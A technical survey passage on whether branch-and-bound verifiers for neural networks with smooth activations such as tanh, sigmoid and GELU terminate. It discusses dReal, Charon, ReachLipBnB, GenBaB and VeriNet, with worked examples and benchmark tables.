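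Their method encloses the network, its gradient and the equations of motion between linear functions. It divides the space of states, which has between two and four dimensions, into triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and cuts a piece along its longest edge whenever the bounds are inconclusive. It proved all six cases:

| Neurons in each hidden layer | Pieces examined | Bound propagation | dReal |
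|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | not applicable |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | not applicable |

In the two cases that dReal finished, it took more than 300 times as long. The graphics card was an ordinary gaming model with 6 GB of memory, so the advantage didn't depend on expensive hardware. However, the people who ran the comparison had built the faster method. All six properties are also true, so the table doesn't show how quickly either tool finds a violation, or how often dReal would return "δ-sat" on a property that narrowly holds. Even with linear bounds, a small network can be hard to verify. The network in the last row has the same two layers of 64 neurons as the one in the first row, and its proof needed three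 million pieces.

Li and colleagues, who work on the competing verifier α,β-CROWN, attribute the poor scaling of solvers such as dReal to their limited use of graphics processors and parallel computing. The enclosures probably matter too, because plain interval arithmetic tends to give looser bounds than linear functions do, as in the drone example, and so needs more pieces. The number of variables can't be the whole explanation, since Kong and colleagues report that solvers of this type have handled practical problems with hundreds of variables.

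The 2026 version of α,β-CROWN that Li and colleagues describe accepts scripts written for dReal, including the setting for δ, after a change to one line. Users can therefore get the faster bounds without reformulating their problems. Li and colleagues expect it to handle many of the same problems at a much larger scale, but they give no timings against dReal.

### Should anyone rely on a property that δ can overturn?

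Gao and colleagues defend the weaker answer on practical grounds. They argue that a system that becomes unsafe under a tiny numerical change was hardly safe to begin with, so a "δ-sat" answer exposes a real weakness. The user can choose δ to match the errors that the system must tolerate. Gao went further in 2014, arguing that reasoning about continuous systems involves numerical errors anyway, and that for properties such as stability, the perturbed question is the right one to solve, rather than the exact one.

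This argument is convincing when δ is a physical quantity. If h is the distance in metres between a drone and a wall, a guarantee that a millimetre's change would break is worth little. The argument is weaker when h is a difference between two classifier scores, since a change of 0.001 in a score may not correspond to any possible disturbance of the image. It is also weak for properties that hold with no margin by design, such as a stability condition that is exactly zero at the system's resting point.

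Gao and colleagues don't extend the defence to mathematical proofs, where there is no physical system to disturb. For these proofs, they suggest rerunning the solver with a smaller δ each time it returns "δ-sat". This will eventually prove a true statement unless it holds with no margin, in which case the runs may continue forever.

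## Charon: conditions under which repeated splitting must end

The loop that bounds, discards and splits boxes can have a guarantee like dReal's if its splits and bounds meet certain conditions. *Optimization and Abstraction* (Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues, 2019) proves such a guarantee for Charon, an early verifier that combines a gradient search for counterexamples with guaranteed bounds. The proof is short, and its two assumptions are special cases of conditions long used in global optimization.

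### The algorithm

Charon checks robustness, so its h is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. Given a box, it finds a point x* by projected gradient descent, which follows the slope of h downhill while staying inside the box. If h(x*) ≤ 0, x* is a counterexample and the search ends.

Otherwise Charon computes an enclosure of all the outputs the network can produce on the box. It uses either intervals or zonotopes, which are polytopes symmetric about a centre. If the correct class has the highest score everywhere in the enclosure, the property holds on this box. If not, Charon cuts the box in two and applies the same procedure to one half, then to the other once it has verified the first.

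Charon uses a learned rule to choose the type of enclosure and where to cut. Anderson and colleagues trained the rule on 12 properties of a network for aircraft collision avoidance. They illustrate the search with a small network that computes "exclusive or" and must assign class 1 to every input with both coordinates between 0.3 and 0.7. A single zonotope for the whole square is too loose to prove this. Charon cuts the square at x₁ = 0.5 and proves the property on the left half, then cuts the right half at x₂ = 0.42 and proves it on both pieces.

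### Why the search may never end

Gradient descent can stop at a local minimum, or just short of the global one, so Charon may miss a counterexample however small the boxes become. This can happen with the two-sigmoid example from the discussion of Tarski's question, treated as a classifier with scores 36σ(x) and 25σ(2x) + 4, which tie only at x = ln 2. Unless gradient descent lands exactly on that point, Charon will keep splitting the box that contains it forever.

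A search that always found the lowest point of h would return ln 2 at once. But as Anderson and colleagues point out, such a search would decide the property by itself, making the enclosures unnecessary.

Charon's search order can also keep it from finding a violation. It must finish the first half of a box before it starts the second. If the first half contains a tie like this one, Charon never finishes it, and so never reaches a plain violation in the second half that the initial gradient search missed. A search that took turns among the remaining boxes would find the violation.

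### Accepting near misses

Anderson and colleagues change one line of the algorithm so that Charon stops when h(x*) ≤ δ, for a small positive δ, instead of when h(x*) ≤ 0. In the example with δ = 0.01, any point within 0.05 of ln 2 ends the search. The point Charon returns is a δ-counterexample, an input at which the property fails or holds by at most δ. The answer "verified" is still exact, like dReal's "unsat". The term "δ-complete" comes from the work behind dReal.

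δ is a difference between scores, not a distance between inputs, so a δ-counterexample may be far from any real counterexample, or the network may have none. Charon returns a single input, so the user can compute h there. A value of zero or less means the input is a real counterexample, while a value between 0 and δ leaves open whether one exists. Anderson and colleagues describe such false alarms as pathological, though they don't report how often they occurred.

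### The proof in a few lines

The diameter of a box is the distance between its two farthest corners. The proof assumes two things:

1. Some fixed number λ below 1 exists such that every split produces two boxes with diameters less than λ times the diameter of the original box.
2. Some fixed number K exists such that the enclosure of the outputs on any box has a diameter less than K times the diameter of the box.

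The assumption about K extends Lipschitz continuity from the network to its enclosures. A function is Lipschitz continuous with constant K if its outputs at any two points differ by at most K times the distance between the points. Interval enclosures of a tanh network satisfy the assumption because each layer of weights widens intervals by at most a fixed factor and tanh never widens them.

Let D be the diameter of the original box. After k splits, a box has diameter below λᵏD, and the enclosure of its outputs has diameter below KλᵏD. For large enough k, KλᵏD is less than δ/2. For any box at that depth, let x* be the point that gradient descent returns on it.

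If h(x*) ≤ δ, the search ends with a δ-counterexample. If h(x*) > δ, the correct class leads every other class at x* by more than δ. Elsewhere in the enclosure, the correct class's score falls by less than δ/2 and each rival's score rises by less than δ/2, so the correct class still leads and Charon verifies the box. Charon does not split the box again in either case, so the search tree has a limited depth and the search must end. Charon is also δ-complete, because it returns a point only after checking that h ≤ δ there.

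The proof requires only that gradient descent return some point in the box, so returning the centre would also work. A good search finds violations sooner, but the guarantee comes entirely from the splits and the enclosures.

### Exhaustive subdivision and bound consistency

Similar conditions appear throughout the theory of global optimization, which seeks the lowest value of a function over a whole region. According to *Domain reduction techniques for global NLP and MINLP optimization* (Puranik and Sahinidis, 2017), Falk and Soland adapted branch-and-bound to continuous problems. The method comes within any positive ε of the minimum in finitely many steps if the splits, the choice of the next box and the lower bounds meet certain conditions. Reiner Horst and Hoang Tuy's textbook gives a general version of this theory, and *Index Branch-and-Bound Algorithm for Global Optimization with Multiextremal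 Constraints* (2011) describes its own convergence results as a special case of it.

Subdivision must be exhaustive, meaning that every infinite nested sequence of boxes shrinks to a single point. *A graphical framework for global optimization of mixed-integer nonlinear programs* (2024) states this condition using the boxes' diagonals, whose lengths must tend to zero along every infinite branch of the search tree. Charon's assumption about λ implies the condition because λᵏ tends to zero.

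The condition on bounds, called bound consistency, is that the gap between the lower bound and the true minimum on a box must tend to zero as the box shrinks to a point. Charon's assumption about K also implies this, because it limits the gap to a constant times the box's diameter. *RS-ORT* (2025), which describes an algorithm for fitting regression trees, combines exhaustive splits with a strong form of consistency to prove that its lower bounds converge to the true minimum.

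The general conditions are enough for termination, although they don't specify how fast anything shrinks. Suppose that a search with tolerance δ > 0 never ends. Each split produces only two boxes, so the search tree must contain an infinite chain of boxes, each a piece of the previous one. Because the subdivision is exhaustive, the chain shrinks to a point p. The verifier could not discard any box in the chain, so all their lower bounds are zero or less. Those bounds approach h(p), so h(p) ≤ 0. But the verifier also tested a point in every box and found h > δ. Since h is continuous, h(p) ≥ δ > 0, which contradicts h(p) ≤ 0. The search must therefore end.

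### Ending without a tolerance

With δ = 0, the same argument gives h(p) ≤ 0 and h(p) ≥ 0. These no longer contradict each other, but together they give h(p) = 0, so an endless search can only close in on a point where h is zero. If the margin is positive, no such point exists, so the search ends with a proof and the user needs no tolerance.

The algorithm in *Index Branch-and-Bound Algorithm for Global Optimization with Multiextremal Constraints* behaves similarly when its tolerance is zero. If no point satisfies the constraints, the algorithm establishes this in finitely many steps, but if a minimum exists, it may reach it only in the limit. A verification query with a positive margin is like the case without a solution, since no input satisfies h ≤ 0.

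If the margin is negative, the search also ends, as long as it eventually processes every box. Charon can fail this condition when δ is zero, because it finishes one half of a split box before starting the other. With a positive δ, the search ends in any order because the whole tree is finite.

The tolerance is therefore needed only for ties and for searches that can get stuck at one. But the user doesn't know the margin beforehand, so if a search with δ = 0 has run for an hour, they can't tell whether it is close to a proof or splitting around a tie without end.

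### How the guarantee fails

Let h(x) = x − tanh(x) + 0.05 for x between 0 and 1. Its minimum is 0.05, at x = 0, so the property h > 0 holds with a margin five times a tolerance of 0.01. Interval arithmetic computes a lower bound by subtracting the largest value of tanh(x) from the smallest value of x and adding 0.05, which gives −0.71 on the whole interval. After five rounds of halving, every piece is 1/32 wide and has a positive lower bound. A verifier that breaks either condition can still run forever on this easy problem, even with the tolerance.

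Repeated splitting may never end if the verifier keeps splitting the wrong side of each box. Suppose there is a second input y, also between 0 and 1, which the network ignores, and the verifier splits only y. The boxes become extremely thin, but x still ranges from 0 to 1 in each, so their diameters never fall below 1 and their lower bounds remain at −0.71.

Splitting x itself can also go on forever and make too little progress. Suppose the splits cut pieces of width 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on from the upper end of the interval. Together these pieces remove only half of the interval, so the piece that contains zero always extends beyond x = 1/2, and the lower bound computed for that piece stays below −0.41.

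Anderson and colleagues write that a splitting rule can easily satisfy their assumption by never cutting at the edge of a box. Both examples follow this advice. Cutting away from the edge makes each piece smaller than the original box, but the ratio of their sizes can approach 1, and the proof requires a fixed λ below 1. Their program chooses between the longest side and the side with the greatest influence on the correct score, and it may cut anywhere between the centre and x*. The theorem therefore covers the program only if its learned rule cuts long sides often enough and leaves a fixed share of the side in each piece.

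Always bisecting the longest side satisfies the assumption. In n dimensions, the square of the longest side is at least 1/n of the squared diameter, and halving that side removes three quarters of its square. Each cut therefore multiplies the diameter by at most √(1 − 3/(4n)). This factor is 0.79 for two inputs, but 0.9995 for the 784 pixels of a small image, where a cut may shrink the diameter by only about 0.05%.

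*On the Exhaustivity of Simplicial Partitioning* (Dickinson, 2012) shows that bisecting a longest edge only occasionally may not make all the triangles in a partition arbitrarily small. The example starts with a triangle whose sides all have length 1, and every third cut bisects a longest edge of the partition. The two cuts in between are unrestricted and can turn one long triangle into three. The third cut can't split all three, so a triangle with a diameter of at least 0.866 always remains. Published articles had stated two of the conjectures that Dickinson refutes as facts. Bisecting a longest edge at every step, as Vertovec and colleagues do, does work for triangles.

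Even with good splits, repeated splitting can fail to end if the bounds don't tighten as the boxes shrink. On the interval from 0 to 1, the tangent to tanh at x = 0.5 is a valid upper line, and its value at x = 0 is 0.069. If a verifier saves time by computing this line once and reusing it on every smaller box, its lower bound for h near x = 0 approaches 0.05 − 0.069 = −0.019 as the boxes shrink. Recomputing the line on each box removes the problem.

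A verifier can leave some variables unsplit if its bounds improve in another way. *A Decomposition-Based Data-Driven Branch-and-Bound Approach for Black-Box Global Optimization* (2026) considers functions that are sums of parts that share only a few variables. The search splits only the shared variables, which reduces the number of dimensions it splits from eight to two in one example. The bounding step divides the other variables into a grid that becomes finer as the search goes deeper. The basic version fits its bounds to sampled values, so the bounds may lie above the function between samples and the search can end with a wrong answer. A corrected version lowers the bounds by an amount that depends on how far any point can be from the nearest sample.

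### How deep the search can go

The proof for Charon also gives a limit on the depth. The search stops splitting once KλᵏD is at most δ/2, which holds when

k ≥ log(2KD/δ) / log(1/λ).

For the unit square with K = 10 and δ = 0.01, where each split bisects the longest side, the diameter D is √2 and λ is 0.79. The formula gives 34 levels, and a tree of that depth could have 17 billion boxes at the bottom.

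This estimate is too pessimistic because it applies the worst factor at every step. Cutting a square gives a rectangle with 0.79 times the diameter, but cutting the rectangle across its longer side gives a square again, with exactly half the original diameter. The actual sizes are:

| Level | Sides of each box | Diameter | Boxes at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1/1024 by 1/1024 | 0.00138 | 1.0 million |
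| 21 | 1/2048 by 1/1024 | 0.00109 | 2.1 million |
| 22 | 1/2048 by 1/2048 | 0.00069 | 4.2 million |
| 23 | 1/4096 by 1/2048 | 0.00055 | 8.4 million |
| 24 | 1/4096 by 1/4096 | 0.00035 | 16.8 million |

Charon needs a diameter of at most δ/(2K), or 0.0005, and reaches it at level 24. The factor of 2 is needed because the two scores can move in opposite directions. A verifier that encloses h itself, in an interval at most K times as long as the diameter, needs a diameter of only 0.001 and stops by level 22.

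For such a verifier, a positive margin m ensures that splitting ends, just as a positive δ does. If h is at least m everywhere, any box with a diameter below m/K has a positive lower bound. With a margin of 0.05, the diameter must be below 0.005. Splitting reaches this size at level 17, with at most 131,072 boxes, whether δ is 0.01 or zero.

The number of inputs affects the limit far more than the tolerance does. With ten inputs instead of two and the other numbers unchanged, the limit is 118 levels and about 3 × 10³⁵ boxes. These worst-case limits assume that the verifier discards no boxes early. The later example of a two-neuron tanh network gives tighter counts.

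Anderson and colleagues tested Charon on 602 image problems, checking whether brightening the pixels above some threshold could change the label. If a hundred pixels can change, the depth limit is far too high to guarantee an answer within the time limit of 1,000 seconds. On the 585 problems without a convolutional network, Charon still solved 2.6 times as many as ReluVal and 16.6 times as many as Reluplex, although Anderson and colleagues class both tools as complete, which is a stronger guarantee than Charon's. Charon found violations in 123 problems, compared with one for Reluplex and none for ReluVal.

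All the test networks used ReLU, so the results don't show how well Charon handles smooth activations, even though the proof covers them.

### ReachLipBnB: one constant for every box

Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2022), in *ReachLipBnB*, use much simpler bounds. They compute a Lipschitz constant L of the function once, for the whole region. On each box, they evaluate the function at the centre. No point of the box is farther from the centre than half the diameter, so the minimum lies between

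h(centre) − L × diameter/2 and h(centre).

The gap between these bounds is at most ε once the diameter is at most 2ε/L, so bound consistency follows from the formula. The method works for ReLU and for smooth activations with bounded slopes.

For termination, Entesari and colleagues rely on a proof from the Stanford lecture notes *Branch and Bound Methods* (Boyd, Ghosh and Magnani, 2003). The proof covers an algorithm that always picks the box with the lowest lower bound and bisects it along its longest side. After many splits, at least one box must have a small volume. Bisecting the longest side also keeps the ratio between a box's longest and shortest sides no higher than 2 or its original value, whichever is larger, so the small box must be short in every direction. Without this limit on the ratio, a box with a small volume could still be long, as in the example of splitting only y.

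The parent box is at most twice as long as the box cut from it, so the bounds on the parent were already within ε of each other. The algorithm chose to split the parent because its lower bound was the lowest of all, which made it the lower bound for the whole region at that moment. The best upper bound was no higher than the parent's upper bound, so the gap for the whole region was at most ε and the search must have stopped by then.

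Charon's proof requires every remaining box to be small, while this proof requires only one small box. Boyd and colleagues stress that its guarantee is still no better than a uniform grid's in the worst case. In their example with five variables, the search discarded nothing for about 100 steps. After 1,000 steps, it had discarded 82% of the volume and the gap was 0.0155. The gap took about another 1,000 steps to reach 0.001.

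Entesari and colleagues measured the effect of ε on a small network that controls a moving point with two state variables. They enclosed the states that the point could reach over five time steps, which required solving 20 minimization problems. The table gives the total number of branches and the running time:

| Version | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic method | 1,100 (0.99 s) | 4,300 (1.20 s) | 8,800 (1.52 s) |
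| Tighter bounds from a trial split of each box | 500 (1.06 s) | 2,300 (1.57 s) | 5,200 (2.38 s) |
| Network trained to have a smaller L | 200 (0.95 s) | 1,500 (1.06 s) | 2,900 (1.23 s) |

When ε was made a hundred times smaller, the basic method needed only eight times as many branches, whereas a two-dimensional grid would need 10,000 times as many boxes. The tighter bounds reduced the number of branches but increased the total running time. Training the network to have a smaller L reduced both the number of branches and the running time.

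ReachLipBnB uses its tolerance differently from Charon. Like the general algorithm of Bunel and colleagues, it estimates the minimum to within ε. For a verification query, it can stop early once the bounds determine the minimum's sign, but it may also end with one bound on each side of zero. In that case, Charon would keep splitting until it verified the remaining boxes or returned a δ-counterexample.

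*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) resolves this situation in the opposite way. Its algorithm checks conditions of the form Φ ≥ 0 for neural controllers, and its simplest bounds are the same as ReachLipBnB's. The algorithm reports success when its upper and lower bounds are within δ of each other and the upper bound is not negative. This guarantees only Φ ≥ −δ, so the algorithm can approve a condition that fails by up to δ, whereas Charon's tolerance can produce a false alarm. A user who needs Φ ≥ 0 can have the algorithm check Φ − δ ≥ 0 instead.

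Wei and colleagues also prove a limit on the depth of splitting. For the unit square with a Lipschitz constant of 10 and δ = 0.01, their formula gives 21 levels, with about two million boxes at the last one. The table of box sizes shows that 20 levels are enough, since the centre-point bound needs a diameter of at most 0.002. The formula gives one more level because it allows for boxes twice as long as they are wide.

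## GenBaB: splitting activation intervals inside a deep network

The termination proofs for Charon and ReachLipBnB rely on input boxes becoming small, which is infeasible for an image with hundreds of pixels. GenBaB, by Shi and colleagues, therefore leaves the input box whole and splits the pre-activation intervals of individual neurons. It is part of the verifier α,β-CROWN and handles sigmoid, tanh, sine and GELU, as well as operations such as multiplication. It proves many properties that bound propagation alone can't, but no published theorem guarantees that it terminates, even when a property holds with a positive margin.

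### What a subproblem contains

GenBaB follows the usual loop of bounding, discarding and splitting. Each subproblem stores a lower limit l and an upper limit u for every neuron, and all subproblems share the same input box. A split at a point p replaces one neuron's interval [l, u] with [l, p] in one copy of the subproblem and [p, u] in the other.

A narrower interval allows tighter lines around the activation, but those lines hold only for inputs that send z into that interval. For example, the one-neuron network h(x) = 0.9 − tanh(x), with x between −1 and 1, has a margin of about 0.138. Here z equals x. On the piece where z lies between 0 and 1/8, the tangent at zero is a valid upper line for tanh, so h ≥ 0.9 − x. Over the whole input box, however, 0.9 − x falls to −0.1 at x = 1, which is outside the piece.

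GenBaB brings in the missing restriction with a Lagrange multiplier, a technique it takes from β-CROWN. Since x − 1/8 is never positive on this piece, any number μ ≥ 0 gives a valid bound

h ≥ 0.9 − x + μ(x − 1/8).

With μ = 1, the two x terms cancel and the bound is 0.775, just below the true minimum on the piece, 0.776. Because every μ ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, the verifier can search for a good value and stop at any time without risking a false proof. In this example, it could have shrunk the input box instead. But when z combines thousands of pixel values, the piece is a slanted slice of the box, and the multiplier lets the verifier keep working with the original box.

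### Choosing the neuron and the split point

Shi and colleagues choose the split point p to minimize the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two new intervals. For a sine neuron on the interval from −2 to 3, the midpoint is 0.5, but the best point is 1.52, close to the sine's peak. GenBaB precomputes these points for intervals with both ends between −5 and 5, in steps of 0.01, and stores them in a table. Building the table takes less than two minutes for each of the four activations. If the table has no valid point for an interval, GenBaB uses the midpoint.

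GenBaB chooses which neuron to split by estimating the bound that each possible split would produce, because computing all these bounds exactly would take too long. When it first bounds h, before any split, it stores two linear functions of the inputs that bound each neuron's z from below and above. For each candidate split, it updates only the relaxation directly after the neuron, then uses the stored functions to express the bound in terms of the inputs without going back through the earlier layers.

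### From 4% to 60%

In the main experiments, Shi and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and let every colour value change by up to 1/255. They removed the images that basic bound propagation could already verify and those for which an attack found a counterexample. GenBaB then had 300 seconds for each of the 100 remaining images. The table shows how many it verified on six of the networks. There, 4 × 100 means four layers with 100 neurons each, and "basic splitting" means midpoint splits with a selection rule adapted from ReLU verifiers.

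| Network | No splitting | Basic splitting | Better choice of neuron | Better split points too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine, 4 × 100 | 4 | 9 | 56 | 60 |
| Sine, 4 × 500 | 4 | 7 | 21 | 22 |
| GELU, 4 × 100 | 44 | 64 | 74 | 82 |
| GELU, 4 × 500 | 27 | 39 | 36 | 39 |
| Sigmoid, 4 × 100 | 28 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
| Tanh, 6 × 100 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

The rise from 4% to 60% on the smaller sine network was therefore measured on hard cases, and most of it comes from choosing the right neuron to split. For the other 40 images, the verifier found neither a proof nor a counterexample. On the large GELU network, the new selection rule alone did slightly worse than the old one, but adding the better split points made up the difference.

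Splitting doesn't always help. Shi and colleagues also tested eight sigmoid and tanh networks from earlier work on handwritten digits, and on two of them GenBaB verified no more images than bound propagation with optimized lines. On one of them, a nine-layer sigmoid network, both methods verified 62 of the 100 images, although attacks had found no counterexample for 92. Shi and colleagues suggest that the initial bounds were too loose, possibly because the networks weren't trained for robustness.

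Vision transformers combine ReLU, which can be split exactly, with multiplication, division and exponentials. On the smallest one, splitting raised the number of verified cases from 1 to 49 out of a possible 67. Splitting only the ReLU neurons gave 47, so splitting the curved operations added just two. The curved operations accounted for a larger share of the gain in a benchmark on power grid operation, where GenBaB verified all 22 properties for which an attack had found no counterexample, compared with 21 when it split only ReLUs and 16 without any splitting.

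### Testing GenBaB against the convergence conditions

Charon's guarantee depends on two conditions on boxes of inputs, exhaustive subdivision and bound consistency. In GenBaB, the corresponding box has one side for each neuron's pre-activation interval. The conditions therefore require the widths of all these intervals to shrink to zero, and the bound's error to shrink to zero with them.

When GenBaB splits a neuron, it saves time by not recomputing the other neurons' intervals. Suppose a first neuron receives z₁ = x, with x between −1 and 1, and a second receives z₂ = tanh(z₁), which lies between −0.76 and 0.76. After a split at z₁ = 0, z₂ can't be negative in the upper half, but GenBaB keeps the old interval for z₂. The lines bounding the second tanh must still hold over that whole interval, so some of the second neuron's error remains however often GenBaB splits z₁.

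GenBaB must therefore split every neuron that contributes to the error, but its selection rule doesn't ensure this. The rule picks the split with the best estimated result. Each halving of a tanh interval cuts the gap by a factor of about four, which leaves less to gain from splitting that neuron again, so the rule will usually select the other neurons eventually. But the estimates could stay too low for a neuron that matters. Halving the widest interval at every hundredth split along each chain would be a simple safeguard. The widths of all the intervals would then shrink to zero, since no split ever widens an interval.

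GenBaB's split points are unlikely to keep drifting towards one end of an interval, as Charon's could. On a short interval, a smooth curve is nearly a parabola, and the area between its upper and lower linear bounds grows with the cube of the interval's width. The total area after a split is then smallest when the two parts have equal width, so the optimized split points approach the midpoint as intervals shrink. For intervals too short for the table, GenBaB uses the midpoint.

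GenBaB can be slow to shorten long intervals. For an interval from 4 to 50, the closest entry in the table is the one from 4 to 5, so the first cut leaves an upper piece less than one unit shorter than the original. Further cuts can keep moving the lower end towards 5 in this way, for at most about a hundred cuts. After that the table has no valid point, and GenBaB cuts the interval in the middle.

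Whether the bound becomes exact depends on the multipliers. Each neuron's error shrinks with the square of its interval's width. If every interval is at most w wide, the bound on h with the best multipliers is therefore at most Kw² below the margin, where K depends on the network. With poor multipliers, this gap may not shrink at all. In the example with 0.9 − tanh(x), a multiplier of zero leaves the bound at −0.1 on the piece from 0 to w, however small w becomes. A search for multipliers that stops after a limited number of steps isn't guaranteed to find the best ones.

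An idealized GenBaB that shrank every interval and found the best multipliers would thus prove any property with a positive margin, once Kw² was smaller than the margin. Even this version could not prove a property whose margin is exactly zero. The actual program doesn't guarantee that it will shrink every interval or find the best multipliers, and Shi and colleagues don't claim that it always terminates.

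### Related proofs from 2026

No proof from 2025 or 2026 seems to establish convergence for a verifier that splits smooth neurons adaptively, choosing each split based on the earlier ones. The closest result is in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Its method divides every neuron's interval into equal segments at the outset and bounds the activation above and below by functions that are constant on each segment. It then searches all combinations of segments for the lowest possible margin. The method is designed to run on an Ising machine, which looks for the best setting of many two-state variables.

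If no segment is wider than Δ, the computed lower and upper bounds each differ from the true margin m by at most CΔ. The constant C depends on the weights and on how steep the activations are. The answer is therefore conclusive whenever m isn't zero and

Δ < |m| / (2C).

The theorem covers sigmoid and tanh directly. It also covers GELU, which decreases before it increases, because GELU can be written as the difference of two nondecreasing functions.

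The required segments can be very narrow. For a network with two hidden tanh layers and an output layer, in which the absolute weights into each neuron add up to 5, the formula gives C = 2 × (25 + 5 + 1) = 62. For a margin of 0.1, the segments must be narrower than 0.0008, so an interval of length 2 needs about 2,500 of them. Sloping lines would need far fewer segments, because their error shrinks with the square of the width.

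This theorem shows that dividing pre-activation intervals can settle every case except a tie. It doesn't apply to GenBaB, because it assumes that all neurons have fine segments from the start and that the search finds the true optimum over all combinations. Li, Liu and colleagues caution that practical solvers may return a suboptimal result.

In *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026) used the program-verification language Dafny to prove that the search ends in the part of their verifier VERAPAK that splits inputs. The proof relies on the finite precision of computer arithmetic. Halving an interval of length 1 reaches the smallest positive single-precision number after 149 steps, so the splitting has to stop. The proof deliberately allows every region to come back as "unknown" each time, so the search could end without reaching a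 decision.

### Counting neurons instead of inputs

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, while a 4 × 100 network has at most 400 hidden neurons. Splitting every input once gives about 10⁹²⁵ boxes, and splitting every neuron's interval once gives about 10¹²⁰ combinations. Both are too many to check, but a verifier may finish if it needs to split only a few dozen neurons. Splitting a few dozen pixels is less likely to be enough, because they rarely account for most of the error.

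The comparison reverses for a controller with two inputs and 100 neurons, where one cut per input gives four boxes but one cut per neuron gives up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Adding neurons worsens the worst case for input splitting only by loosening the bounds, but for neuron splitting it also adds variables to split. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) likewise describes a search space that grows exponentially with the number of activation neurons.

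Most of these combinations contain no input. If the 100 neurons form a single hidden layer and the verifier cuts each interval into eight parts, there are 8¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. But the 700 cuts are straight lines across the two-dimensional input region, and they divide it into at most 245,351 parts. Li, Liu and colleagues cite a more general result for piecewise activations, which says that with a fixed number of inputs and layers, the number of combinations that occur grows only polynomially with the width of the network.

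A neuron-splitting verifier benefits from this only if it detects empty combinations early. The multipliers can also help detect them. If the linear constraints of a subproblem contradict each other, suitable multipliers raise its lower bound arbitrarily high, and the verifier discards the subproblem.

### What VeriNet's authors claim

VeriNet, an earlier verifier from Henriksen and Lomuscio's *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, also splits sigmoid and tanh neurons. It cuts the interval where the activation is halfway between its values at the two ends. For tanh on the interval from 0 to 5, this point is about 0.55, so the upper piece keeps 89% of the length. Repeated cuts still shrink the interval to a point, because each one halves the range of the neuron's output and tanh is strictly increasing. VeriNet also recomputes the bounds in all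 later layers after a split, so it avoids GenBaB's problem with outdated intervals.

Henriksen and Lomuscio claim completeness only for ReLU networks. They prove that, given enough time, VeriNet returns "safe" for a true property of a network with N ReLU neurons after at most 2ᴺ branches. For sigmoid and tanh, they prove only that a "safe" result is correct. Besides "safe" and "unsafe", VeriNet can return "timeout", or "underflow" if rounding still prevents a verdict after it has split all the neurons.

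Later papers often use the word "complete" more freely. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, describe branch-and-bound in general as aiming at complete verification. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write that verifiers "recover completeness" by adding branch-and-bound to linear bounds. That is true for ReLU networks under the conditions given earlier. Their tool, CLIPPER, also accepts controllers with smooth activations, for which they establish only soundness. They cite GenBaB for the soundness of neuron splits and don't address whether the search ends.

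### The time limit comes first

In practice, users run out of time long before a termination theorem matters. Henriksen and Lomuscio tested VeriNet on a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLU neurons, for which their theorem allows up to 2⁴⁸⁰⁴ branches. When each pixel could change by 10 grey levels out of 255, VeriNet proved 1 of 50 cases, found counterexamples in 6, and left 43 undecided after an hour. GenBaB has no such theorem, but it settled 60 of the 100 hard cases on the sine network within five minutes each. Practitioners can reasonably care more about how many cases a verifier settles within the time limit than about whether it would finish given unlimited time.

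On the nine-layer sigmoid network, GenBaB's splitting proved nothing new in 300 seconds. The margins may be very small, the search may need a few more hours, or the bounds may have stopped improving for good, but the verifier returns "unknown" in all three cases. With a convergence theorem, users could determine whether more time could help. If the bounds converge, a longer run will eventually settle every case with a positive margin, but if they have stalled, the user needs a different method.

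When a run times out, its bounds still give more information than the result "unknown". If the lowest bound among the remaining subproblems is −0.02, for example, the run has proved the property up to a tolerance of 0.02, although the user didn't choose that tolerance in advance.

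## A two-neuron tanh network: why boxes pile up near a tight minimum

If the bounds converge and the splits shrink every box, a verifier eventually proves any property with a positive margin. But when the margin is small, it can need a very large number of boxes, most of them near the point where h is lowest. Researchers in global optimization call this the cluster problem and have worked out how it depends on the quality of the bounds. A network with one input and two tanh neurons is small enough to show the effect by hand.

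### The network and its minimum

The network computes

h(x) = c − tanh(x + 1) + tanh(x − 1), for x between −1 and 1,

and the property to prove is that h is positive. The function is symmetric around zero and has its minimum there, c − 2 tanh(1), or about c − 1.52319. With c = 1.53 the margin is 0.00681. The property holds, but only just, since h rises to 0.566 at both ends of the interval. Near zero, h is close to 0.00681 + 0.64x², so its second derivative at the minimum is about 1.28.

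### Interval arithmetic needs 26 pieces

On a box from a to b, interval arithmetic combines the largest value of tanh(x + 1), which occurs at b, with the smallest value of tanh(x − 1), which occurs at a. The lower bound is therefore c − tanh(b + 1) + tanh(a − 1). On the whole interval this bound is −0.398, which is too low to prove the property.

Both tanh curves have a slope of 0.42 at x = 0. On a short box of width w that contains zero, the bound is therefore about 0.42w below the true minimum, and it can be positive only if w is below about 0.016. Away from zero, h is higher and wider boxes are enough. Repeated halving ends with these pieces, counting both sides of zero:

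| Distance from zero | Width of each piece | Number of pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.094 | 1/64 | 12 |
| 0.094 to 0.188 | 1/32 | 6 |
| 0.188 to 0.25 | 1/16 | 2 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 1/8 | 4 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1/2 | 2 |

The total is 26 pieces. The verifier computes 51 bounds, because it also bounds the 25 boxes it splits. Nearly half of the pieces lie in the middle tenth of the interval.

For a margin m, a box at distance x from zero can be about (m + 0.64x²)/0.42 wide. If the cuts could fall anywhere, covering the interval would take about 1.65/√m boxes, or 20 for a margin of 0.00681. Halving allows only certain widths, so it needs a few more.

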